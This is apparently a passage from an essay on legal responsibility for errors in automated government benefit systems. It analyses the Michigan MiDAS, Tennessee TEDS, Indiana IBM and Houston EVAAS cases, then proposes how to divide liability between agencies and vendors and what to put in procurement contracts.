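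Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she didn't see. A year later it found her guilty of fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had stopped reading the agency's messages, but that isn't evidence of fraud.

Counts of the people affected vary. Afane and colleagues report that more than 20,000 people were falsely accused. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Reaches Agreement in Suit Over Computer-Determined Fraud Cases* (February 2017) reported that about 50,000 cases affecting 40,000 residents were under review. An initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

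### What Michigan paid

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of obtaining them dishonestly and demanded $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested on time, but the state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along and returned the money.

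Bauserman and two others sued the agency for damages on behalf of everyone in their position. The agency first argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the day the state first took a person's money. This saved Bauserman's claim but excluded everyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015, as MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) explains. Some of the people who had suffered longest therefore got nothing from this suit.

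The agency also argued that claimants could already appeal under the unemployment statute and so had no right to damages. In July 2022 the court rejected this by four votes to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. An appeal about eligibility wasn't an adequate remedy for someone who complained that the state had taken her property without a fair process. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages, and courts in other states may agree with them. The third would have kept the test that Michigan's appeal court had often used, and would have refused damages under it.

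The majority also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions whether or not they were following official policy. An agency using a hybrid system might argue that its policy excluded loans from income and that the model departed from the policy by labelling a loan as income. Under *Bauserman*, that argument probably wouldn't protect a Michigan agency whose officials acted on the label, though the claimant would still have to show a constitutional violation and not just a mistake.

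The state settled for $20 million, which the legislature had set aside, and a judge approved the deal in January 2024. Of 8,205 eligible people, 3,206 filed claims. After legal fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained for the claimants, or roughly $4,100 each on average. Their lawyers said each would receive more than the state had taken. Most of the 40,000 could be repaid only through the agency's own review of its past findings.

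Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to object to the settlement. Her tax refund was taken in April 2015, after the cut-off date, but an administrative law judge had ruled her ineligible for benefits because she had quit her job voluntarily. She told the court she hadn't. The judge hearing her objection apologised and said he had no authority to change that ruling. The settlement compensated people for an unfair system without reopening the facts of individual cases.

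### The suit against the builders

Cahoo and others sued three companies and 19 agency staff in 2017. The court dismissed one of the companies, SAS Institute, in 2020. According to SAS's lawyers, BSP (2020), the judge found that neither SAS nor its software was involved in the injuries the plaintiffs described.

The other two companies had larger roles. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software for the agency, coded the logic trees the agency had written, and agreed to produce the templates for letters and questionnaires. The agency's witnesses testified that no company employee had chosen the wording of the forms. CSG Government Solutions first advised the agency on detecting fraud and then managed the project.

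CSG's advice makes it hard to assign blame. It recommended spreading earnings over a period, at least where neither the employer nor the claimant had supplied credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". But it suggested that an examiner review each finding the system recommended, and that the questionnaire make clear what would happen to people who didn't reply. The agency accepted the advice that made findings of fraud easier and ignored both safeguards.

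Both companies argued that the agency alone was responsible, because it had decided the policy and they had only carried out its instructions. Lawson replied that the "just following orders" defence has not been respectable since the Second World War, and that FAST had many reasons to question its orders. He thought CSG might not be answerable for its advice alone, but was answerable because it had managed the project.

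The companies also argued that human examiners, not MiDAS, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson thought this missed the point, because staff had to use the same logic trees, so a missed deadline meant fraud whether a person or the software decided the case. Michigan has since barred fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, but a human examiner helps a claimant only if the examiner is free to depart from the logic tree.

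Lawson's order decided only that the plaintiffs could sue. To do so, they had to show that their injuries were "fairly traceable" to the companies, which is easier than proving the causation required for damages.

The claims against officials were less successful. In 2019 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed. The Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019) quotes a report that the judges rebuked staff for blaming a program they were "implementing, overseeing and continuing". But in June 2023 the same court granted immunity to the last two supervisors in the case. US officials are immune from damages unless earlier law clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Earlier cases clearly forbade cutting off current benefits without a hearing, but the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped claiming benefits,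 and the state had sent notices and offered appeals before it took anything from them.

The majority accepted that it "does not make sense" to let a program make findings about a person's intent, and said it would have ruled the same way if staff had run the whole process by hand. The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide whether the supervisors were responsible for forms that didn't give people a fair chance to defend themselves.

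FAST and CSG then paid the four plaintiffs $180,000 to drop the suit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded that it wasn't responsible. Because the case settled, no court decided whether a vendor is liable for coding a client's unlawful rule.

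The companies paid less than 1% of what the state did, but much more per person, at $45,000 before legal costs. The total was small mainly because Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS accused. Most people with a few thousand dollars at stake can't afford years of litigation against a software company on their own.

MiDAS had cost $52 million, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state budgeted $78 million to replace it. The state gave the replacement contract to the consulting firm Deloitte (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

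### Tennessee's missing categories

Deloitte also built TEDS, Tennessee's system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people and began using TEDS in March 2019. People who lost their coverage sued, and in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled largely in their favour.

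A person can qualify for Medicaid through any of dozens of categories, some of which depend on the person's history. Suppose a woman once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly, and lost it because her Social Security pension rose with the cost of living. Under one category, TennCare must ignore those rises when it calculates her income. Software that uses only her current pension would put her over the limit. It needs both the rule and a record that she received Supplemental Security Income to get the right answer.

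Crenshaw found that TennCare had failed to consistently consider every category because of "programming errors and design defects" in TEDS. The system had ignored necessary information that TennCare held, including information that wasn't in TEDS. Some of the missed categories were for people with disabilities, so TennCare had also violated disability law. Most of these errors were in the rule layer or the data it could reach, and a better reading of each person's file wouldn't have corrected them.

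TennCare's letters made the errors harder to find. TennCare told recipients that it had considered all the facts and every basis for eligibility, which Crenshaw held to be misleading. It referred them to a 95-page compendium of its regulations to support its decisions. Every rule was public, but recipients couldn't tell which one had ended their coverage. Crenshaw held that this practice violated both Medicaid law and the constitutional right to due process.

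TennCare also refused a hearing unless the person's appeal raised a "valid factual dispute". Crenshaw held this policy unlawful too. It was especially unsuited to catching errors in the rule layer, because someone whose category the program skipped may agree with every fact in her file.

The only defendant was TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, in his official capacity. The plaintiffs sought restored coverage and changes to the process, not damages. In *Case Explainer*, their lawyers Grusin and Edwards (2024) call the system "Deloitte-operated", but Deloitte wasn't a party. Crenshaw treated the programming errors as TennCare's own violations, so he didn't need to decide who had written the faulty code. He also found that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*.

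This helped the plaintiffs, who didn't have to investigate a software project to prove their case. But the ruling didn't itself restore anyone's coverage. Crenshaw left open whether the state could afford an injunction and sent the parties to mediation over the remedy. In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024) confirmed that the ruling wasn't yet a final judgment.

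### Indiana's dispute with IBM

An agency that loses a case like Tennessee's may try to recover its costs from the vendor. Indiana's dispute with IBM shows what such a claim can achieve. The state hired IBM under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise how it processed applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. It cancelled the contract in October 2009, after less than three years, and the two sides sued each other in 2010.

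IBM's contract included performance standards, service-level metrics and fixed damages for some failures, along with the state's policy objectives, according to the legal research site Midpage. A breach justified cancellation only if it was material "considering this Agreement as a whole". iTnews' *IBM facing $159m bill over botched govt project* reports that the failures the courts identified included delays in processing applications and reviews of existing claims.

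The courts took until 2019 to decide who owed what:

| Year | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Trial court | No material breach proved; Indiana owes IBM $52 million |
| 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court | IBM's breaches were material taken together; IBM keeps about $50 million in fees |
| 2017 | Trial court | IBM owes $128 million, less the fees of nearly $50 million |
| 2019 | Indiana Supreme Court | Award upheld; IBM owes more than $70 million |

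According to Law360 (2012), the first trial judge, David Dreyer, wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case". He blamed both misguided government policy and corporate ambition, and described Indiana's taxpayers as the apparent losers.

Families whose food stamps arrived late gained nothing from the award, because IBM had made its promises to the state. Contract damages compensate the party that received the promise for its own losses, here mainly the cost of getting the work done another way, so nobody had to count how many people had gone without benefits or for how long. The judges disagreed about the value of that work. Justice Slaughter, who dissented in part in 2019, noted that the award treated the approach in the contract as "essentially the same" as a more expensive one, called "Hybrid".

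A stricter contract wouldn't have changed this. If IBM had promised that 98% of its decisions would be correct and managed only 95%, the state would still have received the money. A wrongly refused family would have had to appeal or sue the state.

### Houston's secret scores

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS Institute, which the court later dismissed from the Michigan suit, calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The district had announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. Seven teachers and their union sued the district in 2014.

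The district replied that it had given teachers general explanations and reports, that the score was only one factor in a dismissal hearing, and that SAS didn't have to disclose its secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that this process was unfair. Teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores (quoted in Ravitch, 2017). The errors Smith had in mind included data-entry mistakes and computer glitches.

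The teachers didn't have to prove that any score was wrong. Secrecy usually means that people must show an error before they can get the information they need to show it. Smith's reasoning avoids this problem by treating the lack of any way to check the scores as the legal violation.

The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, without deciding it, and relied on the teachers' constitutionally protected interest in their jobs. Under US law, people who already receive a benefit have a similar interest in keeping it, so the argument could extend to them, but a first-time applicant would have a harder case.

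The district, which couldn't verify the scores either (Education Week, 2017), settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. The district had to stop using the scores against teachers, though SAS could keep its method secret. A benefits agency should probably expect the same restriction if a vendor won't let it explain how a model labels transfers.

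### Agency or vendor?

In all four cases the public body faced the legal consequences of its decisions, whoever had built or run the system. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues for this principle in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*. He says AI doesn't relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend their reasoning, though it can make that duty harder to fulfil. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Officials reviewed the flagged claims without being told why the system had flagged them, and the authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

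On this view, the officials couldn't defend the accusations because they never had the reasons. Buying the reasoning from a vendor doesn't help an agency if the vendor can't or won't hand it over. US courts have reasoned similarly about older technology. Ascher and Lewis note that agencies relying on mathematical models to make regulations have an "affirmative burden" to explain the models' assumptions and methods. In the humanities grants case, McMahon likewise treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own.

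There is also a good case for making vendors liable to the people they harm. A vendor often knows the software's weaknesses better than the agency does, and one that sells the same product to several states can correct a fault for all of them. If officials are immune and the state doesn't have to pay damages, claimants may have nobody else to sue. Payment terms can add to the problem. In WISeR, for example, a company keeps its fee for a wrongful refusal if nobody reverses it.

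A company that sees software treat an unanswered letter as proof of dishonesty can warn its client in writing and, if the client insists, decline the work. The usual objection is that vendors shouldn't decide what the law means, and that FAST, a private company, would have been overruling a public agency if it had refused to code the logic trees. That is a reason not to let vendors rewrite policy, but it doesn't excuse them from warning the agency.

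A more practical objection is that claimants would have to find out which company made the mistake. The Michigan plaintiffs needed years of discovery to learn who had written the trees, who had coded them and who had recommended spreading income. Vendor liability would therefore work best in addition to the agency's responsibility. The claimant could go to the agency for every kind of error, and the agency could recover its costs from a vendor that was at fault. She would need a direct claim against the vendor mainly where the agency is immune or won't act.

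### Responsibility for each kind of error

Applied to the four ways a hybrid system can go wrong, that arrangement would look like this:

| Error | Who answers to the claimant | When the vendor should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The coded rule misstates the law | Agency | It departed from the agency's instructions, or noticed the fault and kept quiet |
| The model misreads the facts | Agency | The model made more errors than promised, or the vendor hid a known weakness |
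| The system misapplies a correct rule | Agency | In most cases, since the product is defective |
| The stated reasons aren't the real ones | Agency | It withheld records, or changed the model without notice |

MiDAS's rule about silence came from the agency, so Michigan had little basis for passing the whole cost to FAST. Tennessee may have a better claim against Deloitte if TEDS skipped categories that the state had told the company to include.

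Responsibility for misread facts is harder to assign, because a model can make mistakes without the vendor breaching its contract. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will label 98% of transfers correctly, and an agency uses it on 100,000 transfers a year. The vendor meets that guarantee even if the model mislabels 2,000 of them. If the 400-euro transfer is one of these, the vendor owes the agency nothing. But the agency accepted that error rate, so it should pay to find and correct the mistakes, for example by showing claimants the labels before it decides.

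Responsibility for a misapplied rule depends on the system's design. If code applies an income limit and gets the comparison wrong, the code is defective. If the agency put its whole policy in a prompt and the model misses an exception, the vendor can fairly reply that it never promised the model would follow forty pages of nested rules. The agency should have tested whether the model could follow them before using it.

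An agency has a basic duty to give reasons it can defend, and it can't pass that duty to a vendor when the stated reasons for a decision aren't the real ones. It may still have a claim against a vendor that deleted the logs or replaced the model during an appeal.

### What to put in the contract

Agencies could prevent many of these disputes when they buy a system. Houston needed a right to inspect the method and to show it to a teacher, a judge or an independent expert, under a confidentiality order if necessary. An agency that can't obtain this right should buy a different product or not use the system in decisions about individuals.

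For a hybrid system, the contract should also require the vendor to keep its records of what the model did in each case until every appeal deadline has passed, and to hand them over quickly enough for a claimant to use them. It should also bar the vendor from changing the model until the agency has tested the new version on old cases.

The contract's performance measures should include wrongful refusals as well as speed. A contract that penalises a late decision more heavily than a wrong one gives the vendor a reason to refuse people quickly. Many people never appeal, so the agency needs to recheck a random sample of refusals as well as count reversals on appeal.

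Indiana's experience suggests a less common clause that would apply when one claimant exposes a fault, requiring the vendor to search for everyone else the fault affected, pay for the agency to reopen their cases, and compensate them for losses such as late rent or bank charges. The contract could let claimants enforce this clause themselves, so they wouldn't depend on the agency to sue.

Vendors would charge more for terms that make them liable for errors, and some would refuse to bid. A small agency has little bargaining power over a company that supplies models worldwide, and may have to accept standard terms that cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The agency would then bear the rest of the risk, and should count it as part of the system's cost when comparing it with paying caseworkers to read the files.
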